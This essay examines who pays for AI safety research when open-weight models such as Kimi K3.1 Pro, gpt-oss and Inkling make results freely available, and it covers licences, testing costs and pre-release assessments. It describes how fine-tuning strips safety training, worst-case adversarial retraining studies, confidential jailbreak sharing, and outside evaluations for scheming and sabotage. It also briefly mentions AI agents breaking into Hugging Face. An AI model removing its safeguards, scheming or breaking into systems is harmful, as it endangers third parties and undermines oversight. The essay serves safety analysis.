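# Who Pays for Shared AI Safety Research When Open-Weight Models Make Its Results Available to All

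## What do open-weight releases share, and what is a public good?

AI safety research is work to find out how AI models can cause harm and to make that harm less likely. It produces papers, tests for dangerous abilities, filters that catch harmful requests, and training that teaches a model to refuse them. This work takes skilled staff and computing time, but using the results is often cheap because anyone can copy a paper or a file. Economists call such goods public goods, and they have long worried that people who want one will wait for somebody else to pay for it.

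The worry matters particularly for open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A firm that releases one gives away the model's abilities and whatever safety work went into it, and gives up most of its control over what users do with the model.

### Weights, data and code

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a very long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers in those calculations, or, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines them, the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The weights come to capture what the model has learned, as the think tank CFG explains in *Beyond the binary*. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, has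 nearly three trillion of them. The same weights encode both a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests and its ability to write code, so anyone who can change them can change how the model responds to dangerous requests.

Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, only through its developer's service or a licensed host. Every request passes through computers that the developer or its partner controls, so the provider can screen requests, block a customer or withdraw the model. A user of an open-weight model needs only the file and a machine that can run it, and the developer cannot recall the file once it is released. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some of these models require specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device.

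An open-source release shares more than an open-weight one, although news coverage often treats the two as the same. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture by Lambert (2026), reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, so that others can replicate the model or study how it came about. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, meets that standard. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because Nvidia publishes much of the training data but not all of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. An outside safety researcher who has only the weights can test how a model behaves but cannot directly inspect what its developer put into the training data or took out.

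Open weights also come with licences. DeepSeek's terms allow anyone to use, modify and sell its models, but Kimi K3's licence requires large businesses that host the model for others to sign a separate agreement. According to Lambert, courts have yet to test much of this licensing.

In late 2026, Chinese firms make most of the leading open-weight models. Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked it first among open-weight models. Its main Chinese rivals are Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, and Zhipu's GLM. Most of the top models by popularity on Hugging Face are Chinese, and developers have built more than 170,000 models on Qwen alone, according to a summary of the site's autumn report by the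 Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face报告*, 2026). The leading American open-weight model is Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December (Amazon, 2026). Amazon compared it with models including Meta's Muse Spark Open, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the French company Mistral's Large 4. The best closed models remain some months ahead of all of these.

### Five kinds of safety output

A safety output is anything safety work produces that others could use. There are five kinds:

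1. Published findings. One example is the evidence that filtering harmful topics out of a model's training data makes the finished model harder to misuse, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) covered in its second update.
2. Test suites and datasets. These are the tasks, questions and software that people use for evaluations, meaning structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) is an open-source example, built to test open-weight models both with and without attempts to defeat their safeguards.
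3. Results of testing a particular model. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks in an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a figure that Constantin (2026) relayed in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.
4. Safety tools. A typical one is a classifier that works as a content filter: it reads requests or replies and flags the harmful ones.
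5. Safety training inside the weights. This covers refusals that a developer trains into a model and also dangerous knowledge that the developer keeps out of it. Before the open release of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data.

The same idea can be released in more than one form, and who benefits depends on the form. For example, data filtering is available to every developer as a published finding, but each must filter its own data and train its own model to benefit. It is also reflected in K3.1 Pro's weights, so anyone who downloads them benefits without doing this work, but users of other models don't.

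Moonshot reports that a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the hacking tasks, compared with 81% for the released version. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so the filtering brought K3.1 Pro from above that rival to slightly below it. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do. The released version still solved far more of the tasks than its predecessor, K3, which solved only 33.3%.

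Safety tools and safety training differ in where they operate. A content filter runs alongside the model. The provider of a closed model can apply one to every request, but anyone running an open-weight model on their own machine can switch it off, a step that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls trivial. A published filter therefore helps downstream deployers, the firms and people who build products on someone else's model, only if they want to use it. The effects of safety training are present in every copy of the weights, but they are not permanent either. Users can fine-tune a model by training it a little further on examples they choose, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes numerous open-weight models that people had fine-tuned specifically to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards. Researchers are working on weights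 that better resist such tampering.

Test results can come from outsiders as well as developers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has compared the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models with those of closed ones, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Developers have been inconsistent about publishing their own results. In mid-2025 *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no published safety evaluations from DeepSeek for its R1 model, and noted that Meta generally gave no quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models. By publishing figures on hacking, Moonshot has disclosed more than either company had at that time.

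### Rivalry, excludability and free riding

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else, as with a loaf of bread. It is excludable if the supplier can in practice keep out people who have not paid. Together, the two properties give four types of good. Most of the examples here are standard and also appear in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), which assesses whether AI can qualify for the policy label "digital public good".

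| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private goods: bread, an hour of computing time | Common-pool goods: wild fish stocks |
| Non-rival | Club goods: streaming services, cinemas, toll roads | Public goods: national defence, street lighting, knowledge |

The modern concept of a public good comes from the economist Paul Samuelson. In *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), he built on earlier work by Knut Wicksell and Erik Lindahl to describe "collective consumption" goods, which one person can use with "no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". That wording covers only non-rivalry. The usual definition today also requires non-excludability.

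A good can be public in this sense even if no government supplies it, although governments often do, and even if it does not benefit the public on balance. A freely downloadable model that helps criminals is still non-rival. "Digital public good" is a separate policy label, with its own standard and registry, which adapt the older idea to software and data.

Few goods fit a single cell of the table perfectly. A subscription to a closed model resembles a club good because the provider can turn away people who do not pay, but each answer also uses a little computing time that another customer could have had. The weights of an open model are non-rival as a file, because one person's download leaves the original intact for everyone else. Running the model takes chips and electricity, which are private goods that the user has to pay for.

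Whether a good is excludable often depends on the supplier's decision. A television broadcaster can scramble its signal and sell decoders, which turns a public good into a club good. A laboratory can post a test suite on an open website or share it only with partner firms. Economists call a good an "impure public good" if it meets the two conditions only partly or only some of the time, and information about software vulnerabilities is one of their examples. Much safety output probably belongs in this category too, since suppliers can restrict access to some kinds more than others.

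Free riding means benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose that five developers would all gain from a better way of removing dangerous knowledge from a model, and that whoever invents the method will publish it. Each will then have the method whether or not it contributed, so each has a reason to hold back its own money and wait. If all five wait, nobody does the work, even though it would be worth more to the group than it costs. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI developers have an incentive to free-ride on one another's safety investments, and that many cannot credibly promise to cooperate, so measures that would benefit everyone go undone.

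This argument is about incentives and does not establish how much free riding takes place. A developer that expects to gain enough from a piece of research will pay for it even if its rivals also benefit. When a second firm adopts a published safety method, the first firm can still use it, and the second firm's customers are better off. Reuse is harmful only if firms do less research because they expect to be copied.

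Charging for access would give the producer an income, but it would also shut out users who could have benefited at no extra cost to anyone. For most club goods, such as films, the person shut out bears that loss. In safety, other people can bear it too. If a small developer cannot afford a good test suite and releases a dangerous model as a result, the model may harm people who had no dealings with either the developer or the owner of the tests. Economists call such an effect on third parties a spillover.

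### Three costs that are easy to confuse

Discussions of who should pay for AI safety often conflate the costs of producing safety knowledge, testing a given model, and dealing with harm after release.

A team pays to produce a piece of knowledge only once. After it has worked out how to filter training data or written a test suite, the thousandth user adds almost nothing to its expenses. The theory of public goods applies most directly to this kind of knowledge, and so does the fear that too little research will get done.

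Testing has to start again with each new model. A free test suite reduces the work, but somebody still has to supply the computing time, run the tests and interpret the results. Old results also go out of date quickly. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, which raised the share of hacking tasks solved from a third to four-fifths, so a tester who relied on K3's score would have badly underestimated K3.1 Pro. Open weights add to the work because users can alter the model after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that a worst-case assessment has to examine the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. The tester must therefore do some of what an attacker would do and then measure the altered model.

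The harm comes later and mostly falls on other people. If someone uses a downloaded model to break into a company's network, the company pays for the repairs and its customers may lose their data. Police forces and software maintainers also have extra work. None of them took part in the decision to release the weights. The developer of a closed model can at least cut off an abusive account once it notices one, but an open-weight developer can't do this for copies that run on other people's machines.

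Saving on one of these costs can increase another. A developer that skips testing before release spends less, but the victims of an attack that testing would have predicted may lose more. Research funding does not cover those losses either, although a good published method may reduce them. Moonshot paid to filter the data and run the hacking test for K3.1 Pro. If a downloaded copy makes an attack possible, the target would be the first to bear the cost.

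## Can anyone be kept from using the results of safety research?

Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro for free, so anyone who downloads them also gets the effects of its data filtering. Moonshot could instead have kept the model closed and charged for access. Developers have much the same choice about their other safety work. They can keep it private, share it with a few partners or sell it, but once they publish it openly online, they lose nearly all control over who uses it.

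The table below shows whether people can be excluded from using each of the five kinds of safety output. Excluding people means being able to stop them in practice, not just having a legal right to object.

| Safety output | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the producer exclude people before release? | Can anyone exclude people after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | No | Yes, by not publishing or by telling only partners | No |
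| Test suites and datasets | Usually not, but a test loses value if its answers leak | Yes, by choosing who sees the questions | No |
| Results of testing a particular model | No | Yes, though outsiders can run their own tests on an open-weight model | No |
| Safety tools | Not the code, but running it uses computing time | Yes, by keeping the tool private or selling it as a service | No, if people can download it |
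| Safety training inside the weights | Not the file, but running the model uses computing time | Yes, by keeping the weights private | No, but each user can remove the training from their own copy |

### Findings, tests and tools

A published finding comes closest to a textbook public good. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) restates the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that invention is a public good because others can copy ideas, so private firms invest less in it than society would prefer. But a laboratory can keep outsiders from copying a result by never publishing it. Leading AI companies do keep at least some safety research internal, according to the accounts gathered in the online essay *On closed-door AI safety research*, although their reasons are less clear. Laboratories can also keep their models private; otherwise there would be no need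 to make them release small "analog" versions of their large models for outside safety research, as the 2025 paper proposes.

Companies can also share findings with some people and not others, which makes the findings a club good. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, signed an agreement to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The flaws include jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. By February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks in confidence, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

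The Forum's executive director testified in June 2026 that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). None of the Chinese firms that make most of the leading open-weight models is a member. Those firms have to find a flaw themselves or wait for someone to publish it, unless they learn of it some other way. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

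The same distinction applies to joint research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that compulsory insurance could push insurers or AI firms into a joint venture on safety research, and describes the result as "essentially a public good". That description is right if the partners publish their findings, but findings they keep among themselves are another club good.

Publishing a test suite can damage it, because a model trained on the questions and answers may score well from memory. VirBench is a benchmark for AI agents that work with virus data. Its creators keep the full dataset private to prevent this and invite researchers to ask for access, as *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) explains. VirBench is not a safety test, but safety tests have the same weakness. One careless user who posts the answers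 online can spoil a test for everybody, so its owner has a reason to be selective about who gets access, even without a financial motive.

Some safety tests are also sensitive because of what they contain. A question about rescuing a failed virus experiment could help someone who wants to grow a virus to cause harm. Test designers can leave out the worst material. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory troubleshooting that could have harmful uses but excludes explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The test is still difficult, with experts scoring only 21.1% on its text-only questions. Designers can also restrict access. The Frontier Model Forum has used its agreement to develop datasets for testing how models handle requests that could serve good or bad ends. It also plans to give the wider safety community some resources that it considers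 too sensitive to publish.

A developer can keep the results of its own tests private, and many seem to publish little. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, the document that describes a model to its users, and 75.2% of the models had fields specific to safety. But these fields often gave only a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing how anyone had tested it. More popular models did not have fuller documentation. A reader of such a card can't tell whether the developer kept its results private or never ran the tests.

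Outsiders can run their own tests on an open-weight model even if the developer publishes no results, and the developer cannot stop them. Testers of closed models depend more on the company's goodwill. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, point out that the company may monitor their work or revoke their access, and that they often cannot verify which version of the model they are testing.

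The producer of a safety tool can choose to sell it or share it. A company that runs a content filter on its own computers can charge for each request and turn away anyone who does not pay. If it releases the filter as a file, it gives up that income. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by the open-weight model developer Thinking Machines, mentions OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which classify content according to a written policy. Developers can download these models and run them without OpenAI's involvement. They still have to pay for the computing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a filter needs computing power beyond what the main model uses.

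### After the weights are out

Developers have several options between total secrecy and open release. They can offer a model only through their own app, let other companies' software send it requests, or let customers fine-tune it on the developer's computers. In each case the developer can still refuse a customer or withdraw the model. Thinking Machines proposes using such options as stages. A developer might first give access to a small group of people who defend computer systems, then widen access to the public while monitoring use, and release the weights only if the evidence supports it.

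Open-weight models "come with no undo button", as CFG puts it. A site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual malicious users. But determined people can find copies elsewhere, and copies already downloaded keep working. A developer that finds a flaw in a closed model's safeguards can fix it for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Because copies also cross borders, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem.

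Many developers use licences to forbid certain uses of their models, and some licences, including the one for Meta's Llama, let the developer revoke permission altogether. These terms only change what users may lawfully do, and the file runs just as well for someone who ignores them.

Even the legal force of these terms is doubtful. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that open licences depend on copyright, which probably doesn't cover model weights. A contract might still bind people who deal directly with the developer, but someone who gets a copy from a third party may never have agreed to it. When they wrote, no developer had sued to enforce such terms, even against people who used open image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent, which almost all the licences prohibited. The San Francisco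 City Attorney did sue operators of websites that made such images, so public authorities can act where developers don't.

Many open-weight models have no such terms to enforce. Only 21.2% of the models Chae and colleagues examined referred to an acceptable use policy, the document that lists forbidden uses, and 61.4% had permissive licences that leave little or no room for such restrictions. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, almost 650,000 of which had licences. About 12% of those licences restricted how people could use the model. They found that tools for checking whether users obey the restrictions were "severely lacking".

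Some evidence suggests that developers ignore licence terms on a large scale. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects and judged that 35.5% of the links between a model and a project broke the model's licence. Only 0.4% of the projects kept the special obligations that came with machine-learning licences. In most of the violations, developers put a project under a permissive licence without passing on the model's restrictions, so the 35.5% figure doesn't measure harmful use. The researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts. The 35.5% figure also depends heavily on how one reads the licences. A European Union compatibility table, which lacks rules for the newer machine-learning licences, flagged only 3.2% of the links.

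Licences probably work best on large, visible companies. A cloud provider that wants to host Kimi K3 has lawyers and a reputation to protect, so it has good reason to sign the separate agreement that Moonshot requires. Somebody who already plans to break into a company's network is unlikely to worry about breaching a licence. Licences may therefore bring a developer some income from big customers but do little to stop criminals.

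### Safety training that users can remove

Everyone who downloads an open-weight model receives its safety training at no extra charge, and many will want to keep it. A shop that builds a customer-service assistant, for example, does not want the assistant to explain how to make explosives, and the developer's work on refusals saves the shop from doing its own.

But users can also remove the safety training, and those who do are not usually the ones harmed as a result. A refusal protects a criminal's potential victim, while the criminal would rather have a model that complies. The download combines abilities that almost every user wants with restraints that mostly benefit other people, and each user decides whether to keep the restraints. Open release therefore shares access to a model more reliably than it shares the model's safety. Thinking Machines accepts that a developer cannot rely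 on refusals as a durable safeguard for open weights, and before releasing its own models, it tested them with the refusals removed.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start seems to last longer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful examples from training data can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. How well this works may depend on the subject. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous knowledge in biology comes from particular documents, such as laboratory protocols, which a developer can leave out, but warns that a capable model might work out the missing material through general reasoning. In hacking, Moonshot's filtering of K3.1 Pro made only a modest difference.

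### What people mean by calling AI safety a public good

Writers who call AI safety a public good sometimes mean different things. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues compare it with a stable climate and the eradication of disease. If the world avoids a disaster caused by AI, people everywhere benefit, including those in countries that spent nothing to prevent it. No government or company could withhold that benefit from them, so in this sense AI safety is clearly a global public good.

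Unlike a safer world, the research that helps to bring it about can be withheld from others. Blomquist and colleagues recognise that the tools and resources behind this research may be excludable or rival. Computing power, research money and skilled staff are both. A company might invent a better way to stop its model from helping criminals and keep the method secret. Its rivals could not use the method, but potential victims would still be safer because this model would no longer help to attack them. A published method is available to everybody, but it makes nobody safer until developers use it.

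They are less convincing when they suggest that safety knowledge will eventually spread because AI researchers have traditionally published their work openly. It often does spread, but the Forum's confidential exchanges show that companies can also build lasting arrangements for keeping it within a group. Their claim that the public-good framing implies universal access to safety knowledge is about how people ought to treat this knowledge, not whether a producer can withhold it.

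The two goods also depend on different contributions. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish "single best-shot" problems, where one breakthrough can serve everyone, from "weakest link" problems, where the least careful participant can endanger everyone else. Producing a new safety method is mostly a best-shot problem, so one well-funded team may be enough. The world's safety also depends on weak links, because a developer can ignore the method and release a dangerous model even if the research has been paid for.

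Tan and colleagues argue that frontier models themselves are impure public goods or club goods, even when the weights are free, because people need private computing power and energy to use them. They compare such a model to a library with free books but a catalogue so large that most visitors must hire a guide. This is a fair description of using a very large model such as Kimi K3, since few people own a machine that can run it.

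However, a good isn't excludable just because people must buy something else to use it. People need a television to watch a free broadcast, and economists still treat the broadcast as a public good. Tan and colleagues likewise say that the books in the library example remain true public goods. The developer of an open-weight model cannot use the cost of computing to keep people out, because people can buy computing from any cloud company. The argument also matters more for some safety outputs than for others, since running a content filter or a large test suite can take a lot of computing, whereas reading a paper about data filtering takes hardly any.

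Tan and colleagues also mention lighthouses, which some countries have financed through charges on ship owners. A captain can see the light without paying, but the ship eventually has to enter a port, where somebody can collect the charge. The developer of an open-weight model has no similar point at which to charge every user. A cloud company that hosts the model could collect a charge, but people who run it on their own machines would avoid it.

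Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, call language models quasi-public goods and treat excludability as something a firm chooses. In their theory, a firm restricts access until the extra immediate profit no longer outweighs the loss of future users, technical progress and reputation. They measure how public a model is with an index that, in its basic version, gives equal weight to three scores:

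Index = ⅓ × c/(c + Q) + ⅓ × (1 − E) + ⅓ × (B − H)/(B + H)

Here c is the amount of use a model can take before it becomes congested, Q is its actual use, E is the degree of exclusion, and B and H are the benefits and harms to third parties. Llama scored 0.767 and Qwen 0.633, ahead of Claude (0.537), Gemini (0.520) and ChatGPT (0.383).

The scores for exclusion, the middle term, make sense. Qwen got the full 1.00, Llama got 0.75, and all three closed models got 0.30. But the scores for rivalry are odd. Qwen got only 0.30 and Claude 0.98, because Zhang and Zhang estimated congestion from limits on hosted services and from numbers of users or downloads. Downloading Qwen does not stop anyone else from using it, so its popularity should not count against it. Without the rivalry term, Qwen would score 0.80 and Llama 0.65. The third term measures whether a model does good, which is a separate question.

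In their theory, a firm can also adjust its level of exclusion over time, which is only partly true of open weights. The index for OpenAI's models fell from 0.86 for GPT-2 in 2019 to 0.37 for GPT-4 in 2023, as the company moved from open to closed releases. OpenAI could choose how openly to release each new model, but it could not take back the copies of GPT-2 that people had already downloaded.

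Thinking Machines argues that "safe open-weight models are public goods" because they let many people take part in development and safety work and inspect the choices made in training. Those are good reasons to value open models, but the weights would be a public good in the economic sense even if the model were unsafe. "Safe" is also a judgement made at the time of release. Thinking Machines concluded that its model Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and it expects that judgement to become harder as its models improve. If a later model turned out to be dangerous, its weights would be as easy to copy and as hard to recall as those of a safe one.

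## What does it cost to test an open-weight model for safety?

Thinking Machines tested Inkling in several ways before it released the weights. Developers rarely publish what they spend on such testing, and most of the available figures cover computing, which is the easiest cost to estimate. A full assessment has other costs, many of which recur with every new model.

| Cost | When does someone have to pay it? |
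|---|---|
| Designing a test | Once, until models master the test or its answers leak |
| Computing | For every model, and again for each repeat of the test |
| Expert labour | Once to write the questions and marking scheme, then for every model that experts probe |
| Outside testers | For every model they examine |
| Testing with the safeguards removed | For every open-weight model |
| Re-testing | After every substantial change to a model |

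### Designing and running the tests

Once a team has written a test suite, everyone else can use it, but suites become less useful over time. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, many leading models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the tests no longer measure their abilities properly. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a tougher version of one popular test would need serious software flaws that nobody has made public. His team would have to buy information about them, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw. A flaw would stop being useful for the test once someone disclosed it, so the designers might have to keep buying new ones.

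The fullest public account of computing costs comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that tests AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) describes 21,730 runs, each an agent's attempt at a task, across nine models and nine benchmarks. They cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 a run.

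Costs vary widely around that average, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the EvalEval Coalition's analysis on Hugging Face. Running one agent through one whole benchmark cost as little as $0.19 for a set of science tasks and as much as $2,829 for GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants. The price depends on the model, the length of the tasks and the software that connects the model to its tools. Spending more does not reliably produce a better score. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent completed 40% of the tasks for $1,577 and another completed 42% for $171.

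The $40,000 leaves out most of what a safety assessment needs. HAL's benchmarks cover coding, web navigation, science and customer service, not dangerous abilities. The figure excludes the work of writing the benchmarks and the researchers' time. It also pays for only one run of each benchmark, although agents' results vary between runs. On one customer-service test, an agent's score can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it must succeed at the same task in all eight of eight attempts. Running every benchmark eight times would cost about $320,000.

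Simple question-and-answer tests can produce almost the same ranking of models with a hundredth of the computing. For agents, the best methods cut the cost by a factor of only two to three and a half, so tests that resemble real work are the hardest to make cheaper. PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce twenty AI research papers, costs about $9,500 per agent.

Two other papers from 2026 report similar computing costs. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* put the cost of 242 agent evaluations on HAL at about $46,000. The median cost of running one agent through eight benchmarks was roughly $800. *Every Eval Ever*, which describes a shared repository for test results, priced about 230,000 evaluations at $221,000 with a mid-priced model and $368,000 with a more expensive one.

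A ready-made safety test can be very cheap to run on an open-weight model. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that running Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, would cost $1.57 for the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 and $197 for the closed model GPT-4.5 at April 2025 prices. For a test like this, computing costs are unlikely to stop a developer from checking its model.

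Finding the limits of a new model's abilities costs much more, because many models perform better with more computing time. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, suggested that thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year. He also found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. To give early warning, testers must pay the high initial price, which a criminal can avoid by waiting.

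### The price of a full assessment

No developer appears to have published the full cost of assessing an open-weight model's safety before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, notes that outside testers generally work under individually negotiated contracts with strict confidentiality, which may be one reason.

*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the access for free. The figure gives a rough idea of what safety testing costs, but it excludes the investigators' pay, and METR was studying a known event rather than assessing a model before release.

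Outside testers can be limited by time and access as well as money. Some told Axios that they used to get weeks with a new model and now get days. They often share a single connection with a usage cap, so they cannot run large tests in the time they have. Anyone can test an open-weight model for as long as they like after its release, but those results come too late to affect the decision to release it.

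Testing also has to continue as models change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that an auditor's assurance should lapse or weaken after such a change, although experts have not agreed on how large a change has to be to count as material.

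These rules suit a closed model better because its developer controls every version. Once the weights are public, other people can change the model without telling the developer. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) advises companies that build on Inkling to evaluate its performance, safety and fairness for their own purpose, language and users before they deploy it. It also suggests adding content filters and monitoring. The advice is sensible because Thinking Machines cannot foresee every use, but it leaves each deployer to pay for some testing of its own, and nothing in the weights forces a deployer to follow it.

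### Testing with the safeguards gone

Because users can alter an open-weight model, its developer must also assess what the model could do without its safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment should test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise calls for testing beyond the methods used for closed models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses that the developer has to do this before release, because it cannot take the weights back if the results turn out badly.

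OpenAI carried out the best-known test of this kind before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss in biology and hacking. Even the version they altered for the test performed worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Gpt-oss might have added slightly to the biological abilities already available in other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

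Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same treatment, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. That would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. This particular bias would therefore lead OpenAI to overstate the added risk, which it still concluded was small.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" does not give the study's cost, but it describes an attacker able to spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The study also relied on OpenAI's own training methods and specialist staff. A small developer might be unable to run a similar study, even with the published one as a guide, because it would need staff as skilled at altering models as a determined attacker.

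### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. Its own staff first tested what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the models could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The staff also tried many other kinds of harmful request, including some that asked the models to act through tools. Because Inkling accepts images and sound as well as text, they ran another set of tests that paired harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

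Four outside organisations then examined Inkling before its release, each with its own subject:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke Thinking Machines' rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
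- Apollo Research looked for behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control, such as scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

According to Thinking Machines, the outside testers found no abilities in Inkling that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed. Where they examined safeguards, they did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker.

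For its worst-case study, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran the weapons and hacking tests on them. These versions gave no new help with these tasks compared with existing open-weight models. OpenAI's study was harsher because OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss better at dangerous work, while Thinking Machines describes only removing the refusals.

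Thinking Machines based its decision on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. It did not consider equal ability to existing models sufficient, so it also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that these features would not add material risk. According to the model card, Inkling still sometimes complies with harmful requests that are indirect or framed as role-play.

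Thinking Machines' published account is unusually clear about who tested what, but it includes no costs. It only briefly summarizes the outside testers' findings, so readers have to trust the company's description of them.

### What Meta left out

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is a narrower assessment of a fairly small open-weight model for writing and reasoning about code. It compares Code World Model with Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, all open models from 2025. Meta allowed each model ten attempts at every hacking challenge, since a real attacker can also keep trying. Code World Model solved 10 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, while the other three solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. In biology, Code World Model performed at or below the level of the others. Meta concluded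 that releasing it was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks.

Meta did not test what would happen if someone retrained the model for harmful purposes. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. This is a poor assumption for open weights, because one expert can retrain the model and share the altered copy with everyone else.

Omitting malicious retraining does not necessarily overturn Meta's conclusion, since an attacker could also retrain the three comparison models. But some models may gain more from retraining than others. Meta acknowledges the omission and says it intends to include malicious retraining in future assessments. Refusals can also distort the scores. Meta noticed that models sometimes described in general terms how to solve a hacking challenge instead of solving it, possibly because of their safety training. These models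 may be more capable than their scores indicate.

### "No worse than what is already available"

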